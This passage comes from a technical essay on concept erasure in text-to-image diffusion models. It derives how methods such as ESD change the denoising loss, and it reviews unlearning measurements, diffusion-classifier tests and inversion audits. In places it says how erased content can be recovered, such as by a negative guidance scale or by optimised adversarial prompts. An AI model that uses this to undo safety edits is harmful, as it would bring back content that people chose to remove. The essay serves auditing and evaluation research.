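With the usual $\eta=1$, the extra loss is four times the squared gap. A model that ignored the prompt would always make the unconditional prediction, so its extra loss would equal the squared gap. In the one-pixel example, let the unconditional prediction be 3. The gap is $2-3=-1$, and ESD's target is 4. The losses are 1 for the original model with the prompt, 2 for the original model with an empty prompt, and 5 for ESD with the prompt.

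These are derivations, not measurements, and they assume that training reaches its target.

If a network had no representation of "church", its loss on church photographs would be about the same with that prompt as with an empty one. ESD's target gives a higher loss than that. To reach that target, the network has to represent the direction of the concept and move its prediction the opposite way. A conditional loss above the unconditional one is therefore evidence that the network still represents the concept. It isn't proof, since the prompt "a petrol station" would also raise the loss on church photographs, and so would general damage to the network. The higher loss would also make a diffusion classifier, which assigns an image to the prompt with the lowest loss, unlikely to choose the concept's name.

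If the edit left the unconditional prediction unchanged, we could recover the original conditional prediction by subtracting the edited gap from the unconditional prediction, whereas guidance normally adds it. In the example, this gives $3-(4-3)=2$. So for a perfectly trained ESD model with $\eta=1$, a negative guidance scale would bring the concept back.

The squared gap works well for ordinary models but is misleading here. With $\eta=1$ the edited model's gap is $-d$, so the squared gap stays the same, while the difference between the two losses changes from $+1$ to $-3$ times the squared gap. The orthogonality principle no longer makes the two calculations agree, because the edited conditional prediction isn't optimal for images of the concept.

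ESD training may also stop short of its target, because Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 steps with one example each. With $\eta=1$, a model whose prediction had moved exactly halfway to the target would make the unconditional prediction. Its losses would match those of a model that ignores the concept's name, even though it had only partly learned the ESD target.

The strength $\eta$ should have a large effect on the loss. The predicted extra loss is 4 times the squared gap at $\eta=1$, 16 times at $\eta=3$ and 121 times at $\eta=10$. The effect on generated images is much smaller. Gandikota and colleagues found that these settings removed 83%, 88% and 92% of the nudity, while accuracy on images of everyday objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. If the predictions are even roughly right, the loss would keep rising steeply after the number of unwanted images levels off.

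### Why ESD matters mostly at high noise

By Bayes' rule, the gap depends on how the probability of the prompt changes as the noisy image changes:

$$d=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

Once the noisy image plainly shows a church, $p(c\mid x_t)$ is close to 1 and small changes to the image barely affect it. The gradient is then almost zero, so the name has almost no effect to reverse. When the image is almost pure noise, the name does shift the expected image, but $x_t$ contains so little of that image that the gap shrinks again. The gap is largest at the noise levels in between, where the picture has begun to form but it isn't yet clear what it shows.

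Images have many dimensions, so this happens at very high noise. In a toy example, one image in 1,000 shows the concept. Images of the concept scatter around their average with variance 1 in every dimension, and all other images scatter in the same way around a different average. The squared distance between the two averages is 1,000. The extra losses, summed over dimensions, are as follows.

| Signal share $\bar\alpha$ | Model that ignores the name | ESD with $\eta=1$ |
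|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.01 |

At $\bar\alpha=0.1$ the noisy image still looks like static to most people, but the edit's effect on the loss has already vanished. A tester who measured the loss only at $\bar\alpha=0.5$ would conclude ESD had done nothing.

The toy world also shows how small the total effect on likelihood could be. The formula of Kong and colleagues gives 6.9 nats for ignoring the name. This is the logarithm of 1,000, as expected, since learning that an image belongs to a group containing one image in 1,000 can raise its likelihood by at most a factor of 1,000. ESD with $\eta=1$ would raise the bound on the NLL by four times as much, about 28 nats or 40 bits, which is 0.0024 bits per dimension over Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent dimensions. For a concept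 that appears in one image in a million, the figure only doubles.

ESD's training procedure should add to this concentration at high noise. It trains on partly denoised images that the model being edited has sampled under the concept's name. As the edit progresses, these samples look less and less like churches, so the training inputs are rarely close to lightly noised church photographs. At high noise, the samples and the noised photographs look much more alike, so we expect the network to match its target there and to remain closer to the original at lower noise.

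### Other targets and other prompts

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, sort erasure methods into those that push predictions away from the original ones, as ESD does, those that replace the concept with another, and those that suppress the network's internal response to it. Their own method aims for the outcome I have called ignoring the name, in which the edited model samples from the original's unconditional distribution. They identify this as the closest distribution that is independent of the concept. The edited model's extra loss under the name should be one squared gap, which makes the conditional and unconditional losses equal. Complete suppression should give about the same result.

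Replacing $c$ with a substitute $c'$ raises the loss by $\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)\|^2$, so the increase depends on the substitute. When concept ablation makes "Grumpy Cat" behave like "cat", the loss on photographs of Grumpy Cat should rise only a little. If one cat picture in 100 shows that animal, the log-likelihood falls by at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. The name should still give a lower loss than an empty prompt, because it still conditions the network on "cat".

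In the toy world, replacing the concept with an unrelated substitute, the other group, would add 250 to the loss at $\bar\alpha=0.5$ and 500 nats in total, far more than ESD. I doubt that a real network would show the full effect. Nobody trains a network on lightly noised churches with the caption "petrol station", so the theory doesn't determine how it would handle them, and it may well follow the image and ignore the caption. Still, the loss under the name could end up above the unconditional loss here too, without any inverted knowledge of churches. To tell the cases apart, a tester can check whether the edited model's loss under "church" matches the original model's loss under the substitute's name.

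Gradient ascent has no target and keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, so the identity doesn't fix the size of the increase. The increase need not be confined to high noise either, since the training usually covers all noise levels equally. Lu and colleagues also test a related method with a similarly open-ended effect, the task vector method, which first trains the network to make the concept more likely and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

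How much the loss changes under other prompts depends on which weights the method edits. ESD's target covers only the concept's name, so any effect on a paraphrase is a side effect. With ESD-x, the loss under a paraphrase should change to the extent that the cross-attention layers process it like the name, and the loss under an empty prompt should hardly change. ESD-u should affect other prompts more. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, parts of the style also disappeared from other artists' pictures, so the loss on Van Gogh paintings could well change under a paraphrase or an empty prompt too.

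The predictions for the loss on concept images, measured in squared gaps where the size is fixed, are:

| Edit | Concept's name | Paraphrase | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the name | up by 1, equal to the empty-prompt loss | little change unless close to the name | little change |
| ESD-x, $\eta=1$ | up by 4, above the empty-prompt loss | up for close synonyms | little change |
| ESD-u, $\eta=1$ | up by 4, above the empty-prompt loss | up more widely | may go up |
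| Wider category as substitute (concept ablation, UCE) | up slightly, below the empty-prompt loss | up for close synonyms | little change |
| Gradient ascent | up without a fixed limit | up | probably up |

### What researchers have measured for concepts

The field's standard metrics can't confirm or refute this table because they score generated images. These include the metrics in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) and in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), which compares methods including ESD and UCE.

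The nearest measurement for a concept is in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). *AEGIS* uses squared distances between noise predictions as a sign of how far an edit has reached. The first, $d_0$, compares the original model's predictions for two prompts. The second, $d_1$, compares the edited model's prediction for one prompt with the original model's prediction for another. When both prompts are the same, $d_1$ is the squared change in the prediction, which by the identity is the extra loss. The third, $d_2$, compares the edited model's predictions for a prompt and for an adversarial version of a prompt.

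They erased "nudity" with ESD and tested four related words. In the original model, "naked" was close to "nudity", while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. After the edit, $d_1$ had grown for "nudity" and "naked" but had changed little for the other three. This fits the prediction that erasing a name also affects its close synonyms but mostly leaves more distant words for the same subject unchanged. The edited model still generated nudity for 20.42% of the test prompts, and for 76.05% after an attack optimised the prompts against it.

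Li and colleagues respond by making ESD push away from an optimised text embedding instead of the word "nudity". The embedding is meant to sit near the centre of the whole family of words. The two success rates fell to 6.38% and 26.06%.

They also prove a lower bound on the change. Let $\Delta_T$ be the squared distance between the original prediction and the training target at the last, noisiest step, and let $\delta$ be the remaining training error. The squared change at that step is at least $(\sqrt{\Delta_T}-\sqrt{\delta})^2$. For example, if $\Delta_T$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 25, the change is at least 25. With perfect training, $\delta$ is zero and the bound becomes $\Delta_T$, which for ESD is $(1+\eta)^2$ times the squared gap, as derived above. The argument seems loose in one detail, because the proposition assumes a small error on average over all steps, but the conclusion needs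 a small error at the last step.

Li and colleagues compute these distances at the last step, where the input contains almost nothing of any image. The distances therefore describe how the network responds to words at the noisiest end of the range, not its loss on concept images. In the toy world, the name had a larger effect at slightly lower noise. Repeating the measurement on noised photographs at several noise levels would test the ESD prediction directly.

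### What researchers have measured for single images

Direct evidence about likelihood comes from data unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular training images rather than a whole concept. A model that has forgotten one celebrity photograph should still be able to draw faces, including similar ones, so success at data unlearning doesn't show that a method can remove everything a model knows about a concept such as churches.

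Alberti and colleagues measured the NLL of forgotten images in two experiments, both with models that take no prompt. In the face experiment, they removed six faces, one at a time, from a model trained on the 30,000 portraits of CelebA-HQ, with 60 training steps per face. In the other, they trained a model on handwritten digits (MNIST) with one picture of a T-shirt mixed in at a rate of 1%, then removed the T-shirt.

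SISS combines ordinary training on the images to keep with gradient ascent on the images to forget. To halve the computation, it uses the same noisy input for both parts, and a setting $\lambda$ determines how often that input comes from a forgotten image. EraseDiff, a rival method, trains the network to predict random noise on the forgotten images.

| Method | Face: NLL | Face model: FID | T-shirt: NLL | T-shirts among samples |
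|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.257 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0.74% |
| Retraining without the image | – | – | 6.17 | 0% |
| Ordinary training on the rest | 1.240 | 19.6 | 1.19 | 0.04% |
| SISS, $\lambda=0$ | 1.241 | 20.1 | 1.04 | 0.003% |
| SISS, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.442 | 25.1 | 8.09 | 0% |
| SISS with separate inputs | 1.592 | 20.1 | 8.68 | 0% |
| EraseDiff | 4.445 | 117.8 | 12.04 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 6.844 | 334.3 | 15.79 | – |

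EraseDiff has the same problem as gradient ascent: the large increase in NLL comes with a badly damaged generator.

Ordinary training on the remaining faces made the removed face slightly more likely, lowering its NLL from 1.257 to 1.240. *ReTrack* explains that this approach hardly affects the forgotten image because the training inputs are noisy versions of the images to keep. The network gets almost no training near the forgotten image, so its predictions there stay the same. ESD may leave predictions on lightly noised photographs of the concept unchanged for the same reason.

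The T-shirt rows show that generation can change much more than likelihood. With $\lambda=0$, SISS cut the share of T-shirts among the samples about 250-fold, while the NLL rose only from 1.00 to 1.04. These results are compatible because a 250-fold drop in probability is 8 bits, or 0.01 bits per dimension when spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, assuming the NLL is in bits per dimension, as is usual. At $\lambda=0.5$ the NLL rose by 7.09, which on the same assumption is more than 5,000 bits. That is far more than needed to keep the T-shirt from appearing in a sample of 30,720, and it puts the NLL above the retrained model's.

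A CelebA-HQ portrait has 196,608 numbers, so the rise from 1.257 to 1.442 bits per number in data unlearning amounts to some 36,000 bits. In the toy world, an ESD edit that hit its target exactly would raise the bound by around 40 bits. If ESD changed the bound on concept images by as much as data unlearning does, the edit would have done much more than reverse the effect of a word.

*ReTrack* repeated both experiments with its own method, which trains the network to denoise a noised forgotten image towards its ten nearest neighbours among the images to keep. Over ten faces, the mean NLL (± standard deviation) was 1.29 ± 0.13 before unlearning, 1.44 ± 0.27 after SISS and 1.51 ± 0.25 after ReTrack. On ten small photographs from CIFAR-10, it was 3.22 ± 0.36 before, 3.21 ± 0.37 after SISS and 3.44 ± 0.32 after ReTrack. These changes call for caution because each is smaller than the standard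 deviation after unlearning.

Much of that spread presumably comes from differences between the images, so the change for each image would be a sharper measure. But SISS left the average NLL on CIFAR-10 unchanged even though the model had become worse at restoring the forgotten pictures from partly noised copies, with the similarity between original and restored picture falling from 0.54 to 0.45. The length of training also matters. SISS took the T-shirt to 4.53 after 50 steps in ReTrack's experiments and to 8.09 after 300 steps in those of Alberti and colleagues.

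### How the change depends on the noise level

*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2026) divides the 1,000 noise steps into three phases. Above step 750, the noisy image doesn't yet determine what kind of picture will emerge. Between steps 750 and 250 the content takes shape, and below step 250 the model refines details. These boundaries are approximate, and the earlier studies the paper cites put the upper one anywhere from 500 to 800. The amount of noise at a given step also differs between models. Step 750 leaves about 6% of the signal variance in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.3% in the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

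One of their measurements is directly relevant to the ESD derivation. They computed the gap between conditional and unconditional predictions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, for prompts that make the model reproduce a training image, and found that it peaked in the noisiest phase, as it does in the toy world. The evidence is indirect, because these prompts are an extreme case and the gap for "a church" may behave differently.

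For models without prompts, the critical range was at lower noise levels. After SISS removed a face, the gradient of the loss on that face grew most at the middle steps. In a small experiment on two-dimensional points, gradient ascent on only the least noisy steps didn't produce forgetting and damaged the points that the model should have kept. The researchers therefore recommend the middle steps for removing an image from a model without prompts, and the noisiest steps for breaking the link between a prompt and an image.

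Park and Park also tested whether training in one phase affects predictions in the others. Training on the noisiest quarter of the steps barely changed the other predictions, with squared changes of about 0.001 on a scale where the change in the targeted phase is 1. Training on the least noisy quarter had much larger effects elsewhere, with changes of 0.75 in the middle phase and 0.49 in the noisiest. ESD's target implies an edit that acts mainly at high noise. If the first result carries over to concept erasure, such an edit could leave the network's ability to denoise a recognisable church almost intact.

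They also report errors from two membership inference attacks, which use a model's noise predictions to guess whether an image was in its training data. Images not in the original model's training data gave errors 1.32 and 1.12 times those of training images. After SISS, the errors on the unlearned images were 108 and 278 times those of training images. Restricting the unlearning to selected steps and to coarse image structure reduced these ratios to about 6 and 53, still far above those of unseen images. An unusually high loss can thus reveal which images were unlearned, just as a conditional loss above the unconditional one could reveal an erased concept.

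Park and Park's only experiment on a concept applies SISS to nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They judge the outcome by running a nudity detector on generated pictures and do not measure the loss on images of nudity.

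## Can an erased model still classify images of the erased concept?

A text-to-image diffusion model can classify images without further training. A diffusion classifier takes a photograph and a list of candidate prompts, and picks the prompt that gives the lowest denoising loss. Running this classifier on an erased model with photographs of the erased concept should show whether the model can still distinguish the concept from others, even if it no longer generates it.

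Researchers have suggested tests of this kind more often than they have run them. No study seems to have published a diffusion classifier's accuracy on a class erased from its underlying model, so any claim about that accuracy is still a prediction.

### The classifier step by step

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, describe this procedure:

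1. Pick a noise level at random and draw a noise array.
2. Mix the noise into the image.
3. Run the network on that noisy image once per candidate prompt, and record the denoising loss each time.
4. Repeat with new noise levels and new noise, and average the losses for each prompt.
5. Choose the prompt with the lowest average.

Here is an invented example with a photograph of a church, three prompts and three draws.

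| Noise step | "a church" | "a castle" | "a petrol station" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| 500 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| 800 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Average | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.118 |

The classifier outputs "a church". The loss varies by 0.178 between draws and by at most 0.008 between prompts within a draw, so the result would be mostly due to chance if each prompt had its own noise. Using a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, Li and colleagues show that the loss varies widely between noise arrays, while the difference in loss between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" is much steadier.

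The justification is Bayes' rule. For an image $x$ and candidate prompts $c_1, c_2, \dots$,

$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c_i)\,p(c_i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid c_j)\,p(c_j)}$$

If every prompt is equally probable beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel and the best prompt is the one that makes the image most likely. Nobody can compute $p(x\mid c)$ directly, so the ELBO takes its place. Li and colleagues then drop the ELBO's weights, which leaves

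$$p(c_i\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss under prompt $c_i$. Without the weights these values aren't true probabilities, and only the ranking of the prompts is useful. The ranking does benefit, though. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the unweighted loss gave 77.5% accuracy and the weighted bound 71.6%.

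### How accurate unedited models are

Li and colleagues' classifier, which uses Stable Diffusion 2.0 with no extra training, correctly classified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs, 88.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.3% of photographs of cat and dog breeds. Its accuracy at identifying aircraft models was only 26.4%. On ImageNet, a small version of CLIP scored 58.2% and a much larger one scored 76.8%.

Their comparison with an ordinary classifier is especially relevant to erasure. They trained the classifier on images that Stable Diffusion had generated from the class names, and it reached only 18.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion's noise predictions could distinguish far more classes than the classifier learned to distinguish from those images.

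*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) developed the idea in parallel, using Google's Imagen as well as Stable Diffusion, and suggested similar experiments for studying toxicity and bias in trained models. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that adjusted the weighting of noise levels, optimised the noise itself, and extended the method to matching images with captions. It also notes that accuracy depends on the kind of images and the choice of noise levels.

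Computing time is manageable for a short list of candidates. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a single graphics card to classify one photograph by breed. They gave every breed 25 draws, kept the five with the lowest losses and gave those 225 more. An ImageNet photograph took about 1,000 seconds because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. At the same speed, testing an original and an edited model on 100 photographs, with ten candidate prompts and 250 draws each, would take a little over an hour in total. A tester should give every candidate all 250 draws, because early elimination might discard the erased concept's name after 25 and leave only a rough estimate of how far its loss was above the lowest.

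### What high, chance and below-chance accuracy would mean

Accuracy on the erased class is the share of held-out concept images for which the concept's name gives the lowest loss. Neither high accuracy nor chance accuracy (10% with ten candidates) necessarily shows whether the model retained knowledge of the concept.

The church example shows why that is too simple. Suppose an empty prompt gives a loss of 0.115 on the photograph, and an edit changes only the prediction for "a church", so the other two prompts keep their losses of 0.114 and 0.118.

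| Effect of the edit on "a church" | Its loss | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | church |
| It behaves like "a building" | 0.113 | church |
| It behaves like an empty prompt | 0.115 | castle |
| It matches ESD's target with $\eta=1$ | 0.124 | castle |

The ESD figure comes from the earlier derivation: the squared gap is 0.003, and the edit adds four of them.

If "a church" behaves like an empty prompt, it fits a church photograph worse than "a castle" does but better than "a petrol station" does. Without the castle on the list, the classifier outputs "a church" again. An empty prompt fits the photograph better than a prompt for something unlike a church because it doesn't steer the network towards anything in particular. So a model for which "church" had become meaningless could still get high accuracy by elimination, as long as none of the other options looked much like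 a church. In the earlier toy example with two groups of images, using the other group's name lowers the likelihood far more than ignoring the concept's name does.

A tester can guard against this by adding an empty prompt and a nonsense word to the candidates. If the concept's name gives a lower denoising loss than both on pictures of the concept, the name still improves the network's predictions. That would show that the model can distinguish churches from other things when given their name, but not that church photographs are as likely under the model as before erasure, since the classifier only compares prompts.

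Accuracy well below chance is harder to explain without retained knowledge. A student who answers every question wrong on a long true-or-false exam must know the answers. A network with no information about churches couldn't rank "church" last specifically on photographs of churches, but one that has learned ESD's target might.

Establishing below-chance accuracy takes a fair number of photographs. With ten candidates, a randomly ranked name would miss first place on all 20 photographs about 12% of the time, but on all 100 only about 0.003% of the time. The name's average rank is a more sensitive measure. Over 20 photographs, a randomly ranked name would usually average between 4.2 and 6.8, so an average close to 10 would stand out. Comparing the name's rank with the nonsense word's is better still, because a meaningless prompt may rank near the top by elimination.

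An edit that garbled the name could also put that name last. The loss under "a church" on photographs of other things helps to distinguish the two cases. With $\eta=1$, ESD's target is as far from the unconditional prediction as the original prediction was, but on the opposite side. The unconditional prediction is close to optimal for ordinary photographs, so the average loss under "a church" on them should stay about the same. Garbling the name would probably raise the loss on all kinds of photographs.

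### Would ESD really push the name to the bottom?

It should, under one condition. Let $d$ be the original gap between the conditional prediction for "a church" and the unconditional one, and let $d'$ be the same gap for a rival prompt. Measure their sizes as root mean squares over noisy church photographs. Compared with the original loss under "a church", the rival's loss is higher by $\|d'-d\|^2$ and the erased name's loss by $(1+\eta)^2\|d\|^2$. Since

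$$\|d'-d\|\;\le\;\|d'\|+\|d\|,$$

the erased name has the higher average loss whenever $\|d'\|<\eta\,\|d\|$. With $\eta=1$, this holds if the rival prompt shifts the prediction on church photographs less than the word "church" did.

The condition fails at most noise levels in the toy world. These are the increases in loss on images of the concept over the original model's loss under the concept's name.

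| Signal share $\bar\alpha$ | Name that does nothing | Name after exact ESD, $\eta=1$ | Wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 4.5 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 24 | 9.9 |
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 48 |

When the image is almost entirely noise, the erased name has the highest loss. From $\bar\alpha=0.02$ upwards, the wrong prompt has a higher loss than the erased name, and the difference grows as the image gets clearer. Only about the noisiest eighth of Stable Diffusion 1.4's steps fall below this threshold. A classifier that averaged the loss over all steps would still classify nearly every image correctly, even though the ESD edit had met its target exactly.

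A real network may be less sensitive to a wrong prompt once the picture is clear, which would make ESD's effect matter more. But when Li and colleagues classified breed photographs with a single noise level, accuracy was highest near step 500 of 1,000. About 28% of the signal variance remains at that step, far more than at the levels where ESD's target has its main effect in the toy world. The most useful level may be noisier for classes that are easier to tell apart than breeds, such as churches and petrol stations.

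For ESD, accuracy on the erased class should therefore fall below chance at the noisiest steps but may stay high at the middle ones, which provide much of the information in an average over all steps. That average alone could hide the below-chance accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for several ranges of noise would take no extra network runs.

### When the edit cuts only the link to the name

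Accuracy can also fall sharply when the denoising network is unchanged. *CLIPErase* (2024) edits CLIP, whose text encoder turns prompts into the numbers that Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers use. Replacing only the generator's text encoder with the edited one reduced the share of images in which a detector found an apple from 100% to 2%.

A diffusion classifier that used the edited encoder would probably stop recognising apples by name, except by ruling out the other classes. Restoring the original encoder would return its noise predictions, and therefore its accuracy, to exactly what they were before the edit. Accuracy under the name can therefore be low even when the denoising network has lost nothing.

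Ordinary image classifiers have a similar problem. According to *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), recent analyses suggest that several unlearning methods mainly suppress the forgotten class's output score and leave the network's internal features largely unchanged.

To test whether erasure removed a concept or only cut its link to a name, one can refer to the concept in other ways, most easily with synonyms. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) erased "airplane", then generated 200 images using the words "jet", "aircraft" and "plane", and checked them with CLIP. A diffusion classifier could use the same words as candidate prompts when classifying real photographs.

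A description, such as "a stone building with a steeple and stained-glass windows", is further from the concept's name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) treats a keyword as too narrow to represent a concept and erases a varied set of prompts instead. It reports better erasure and more resistance to recovery attacks than keyword-based methods. If that is right, classification by description should survive keyword-based erasure more often than erasure with varied prompts. The prompts for the other classes should also be descriptions, because a long, detailed prompt might lower the loss whatever the class.

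The third option, textual inversion, does not require the tester to describe the concept in words. It adjusts the numerical embedding of a made-up word until the denoising loss on a handful of images is low. The tester can learn such a word from photographs of the concept and then use it as a candidate label when classifying other images.

*Forget-Me-Not* (2023) used textual inversion as an early measure of forgetting. For a model edited to forget Elon Musk, the researchers learned one embedding with the original model and another with the edited one, using the same photographs. They compared each with the embedding of the name "Elon Musk" and counted a drop in similarity as forgetting, averaging over five runs because the learned embeddings vary. But this only measures how close the learned embedding is to the name. If an edit removed only the link to the name, the learned embedding might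 be far from the name's embedding and still describe Musk. Classification accuracy would test whether it still describes him, regardless of that distance.

A learned word can also bring in information that the model had lost. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it consists of 768 numbers, enough to describe a church as a mixture of stone, towers and tall windows. The other candidates need learned words too, because otherwise only one candidate's loss has been directly minimised. Learning a word for an object that the original model never handled well would also help show how much accuracy the procedure can produce on its own.

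With those precautions, the results might be read as follows, where "fails" means that a prompt does no better than a nonsense word.

| Concept's name | Synonyms and descriptions | Learned word | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | work | works | The edit cut the link to one name |
| fails | fail | works | The edit covers the usual words for the concept, but the network still distinguishes its images |
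| worse than a nonsense word | may work | works | An ESD-type edit inverted the name |
| fails | fail | fails | The network has lost the distinction, or the learned word is poor |

### What researchers have run instead

The classification accuracies in papers on erasure nearly always come from running an outside classifier on generated images. The outside classifier may itself be a diffusion classifier. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use an unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 to classify images that erased models generate.

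In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues use a diffusion classifier during the edit. They find that the generation of each concept depends on a small set of noise levels, so they use the classifier to locate those levels and concentrate the edit there. This use of the classifier doesn't measure what the edited model retains. Targeting those levels would also complicate a later test, because the classifier would probably rely most on them. Its accuracy could fall sharply even if the model's predictions at other noise levels changed little.

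Shi and colleagues review audits of erased models, including learned embeddings, adversarial prompts, image inversion, and light retraining, but none that use a diffusion classifier.

The closest experiment tested models that had gained a concept rather than lost one. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on five images of a new subject, such as a particular lamp or dog, and ran Li and colleagues' classifier before and after. They averaged the results over ten subjects. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a popular customisation method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 75.9%, and the worst-affected class lost 32.4 points. Some classes in other datasets lost more than 60 points. Photographs of vacuum cleaners, for example, were classified as microwaves, drills or laptops.

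Most of the affected classes had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so if a model with churches erased lost 30 points on churches, that could be ordinary damage from changing the weights. The drop on the erased class needs to be compared with the drops on many other classes, including the largest. Laria and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising the fine-tuned model for departing from the original's noise predictions, which brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to 81.0%.

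The same paper looks at models with nudity erased by ESD, concept ablation and a third method, but only compares how similar their generated images are to the original model's. The classifier and the erased models were both available, so combining them would have been a small step.

*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot accuracy for erased models, but with a different kind of classifier. The edited model generates 240 images for each class, CLIP embeds them, and the average embedding becomes the class's prototype. Each test photograph gets the label of the nearest prototype. The erased concept was nudity, but the test classes were everyday objects, flowers and foods.

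SPM lost up to 18.9 points on a CIFAR-10 class, while its FID of 3.6 indicated little change. EraseDiff lost 91.9 points on its worst CIFAR-10 class and 98.1 on its worst flower class, and was close to unusable. These losses are good evidence of damage to other concepts. For the erased concept itself, the prototype method would be another generation-based test. If a model avoided generating churches, its church prototype would be made from pictures of something else, and church photographs would not match it, even if the model's noise predictions still distinguished churches.

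### How the classifier's biases could distort the result

Fathi and colleagues tested what diffusion classifiers rely on, looking at backgrounds, object size, and the matching of attributes to objects. They used Stable Diffusion 2, with 50 evenly spaced noise levels for most tasks, and compared it with a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder, so differences between the two shouldn't come from how they process the prompt.

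The background results are the most worrying for a test of erasure. The researchers took photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and replaced the backgrounds.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated to suit the class | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Altered in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

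The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell 15 to 19 points when the background clashed with the object, about two and a half times as much as CLIP's. The denoising loss is summed over the whole image, and the background accounted for more of the error than the object at every noise level.

A model with churches erased could therefore still classify a photograph as a church from the gravestones and the lawn, and a parachute photograph might be easy to classify from the sky alone. The tester would mistake this for knowledge of the object. Cutting the object out and pasting it onto an unrelated background would help, if the original model can still recognise it there. Fathi and colleagues also conclude that reliance on the background grows with the noise level, so it should be strongest at the high noise levels where ESD's effect is easiest to detect.

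Object size can have the opposite effect. In scenes of two to five objects, the classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. It chose correctly 95.3% of the time when the changed object was the largest, and 58.5% of the time when the changed object was smaller and a large one dominated the picture. CLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8%. A further analysis attributed the drop to object size and found that word order had little effect.

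Averaging the loss over the whole picture makes small objects unreliable for testing an erased model. If a church fills a tenth of a photograph and the edit raises the loss within it by 0.04, the average rises by only 0.004, and differences in how well the prompts fit the landscape could easily be larger. Photographs in which the concept is small might hide both an inversion and a real loss of knowledge, so the tester should choose close views or score only the region that contains the object.

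Attribute errors matter most for descriptions. Fathi and colleagues showed the diffusion classifier two fruits or vegetables with a prompt about the colour of one. With natural colours, it chose the right colour 21.2% of the time and the other object's colour 64.0% of the time. CLIP did worse, at 11.2% and 86.7%. With unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, the diffusion classifier chose correctly 61.5% of the time. They conclude that the errors come from learned associations between objects and their usual colours.

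A tester who replaces "church" with "a building with a cross on top" therefore can't be sure that the classifier connects the cross with the building. The description might score best because of a cross on a nearby grave. In the natural-colour scenes, the misplaced errors appeared at noise levels above about step 600 and were worst near step 800, a range that an earlier study recommended for better accuracy on attributes.

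These biases also affect the original model, so testing it on the same photographs with the same prompts partly controls for them. It also shows how accurately the model classified images before the edit. Fathi and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different architecture, and found the same biases but much weaker classification. On photographs with their original backgrounds, it scored 42.1%, compared with 91.4% for Stable Diffusion 2. If an erased version of Stable Diffusion 3 recognised 40% of church photographs, the edit could have barely affected its ability to classify them.

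## Do images of the erased concept still come from likely starting noise?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues test erased models in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) by taking a picture of the erased concept, such as a church, and finding the starting noise that would produce it. They do this with inversion, which runs the deterministic sampler backwards. If the starting noise looks like an ordinary random draw, the model could in principle make the picture by chance. They hypothesize that a properly erased model has no likely starting noise that reproduces a good image of the concept.

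The test needs the model's weights, a set of images that show the erased concept, and a reference set of images that don't. The tester inverts each image to noise with the edited model, then runs the sampler forwards from that noise. The tester then measures how closely the new image matches the original and how likely the noise is.

### How the test scores an image

The measure of reconstruction quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

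$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared pixel error}}$$

Rusanovsky and colleagues count 25 dB or more as high quality. At 25 dB a pixel is typically off by 14 on a scale of 0 to 255, and at 34 dB it is off by 5.

The likelihood of the noise comes from the standard normal distribution. For a starting noise $z_T$ made of $D$ numbers,

$$\text{NLL}(z_T)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{\|z_T\|^2}{2}$$

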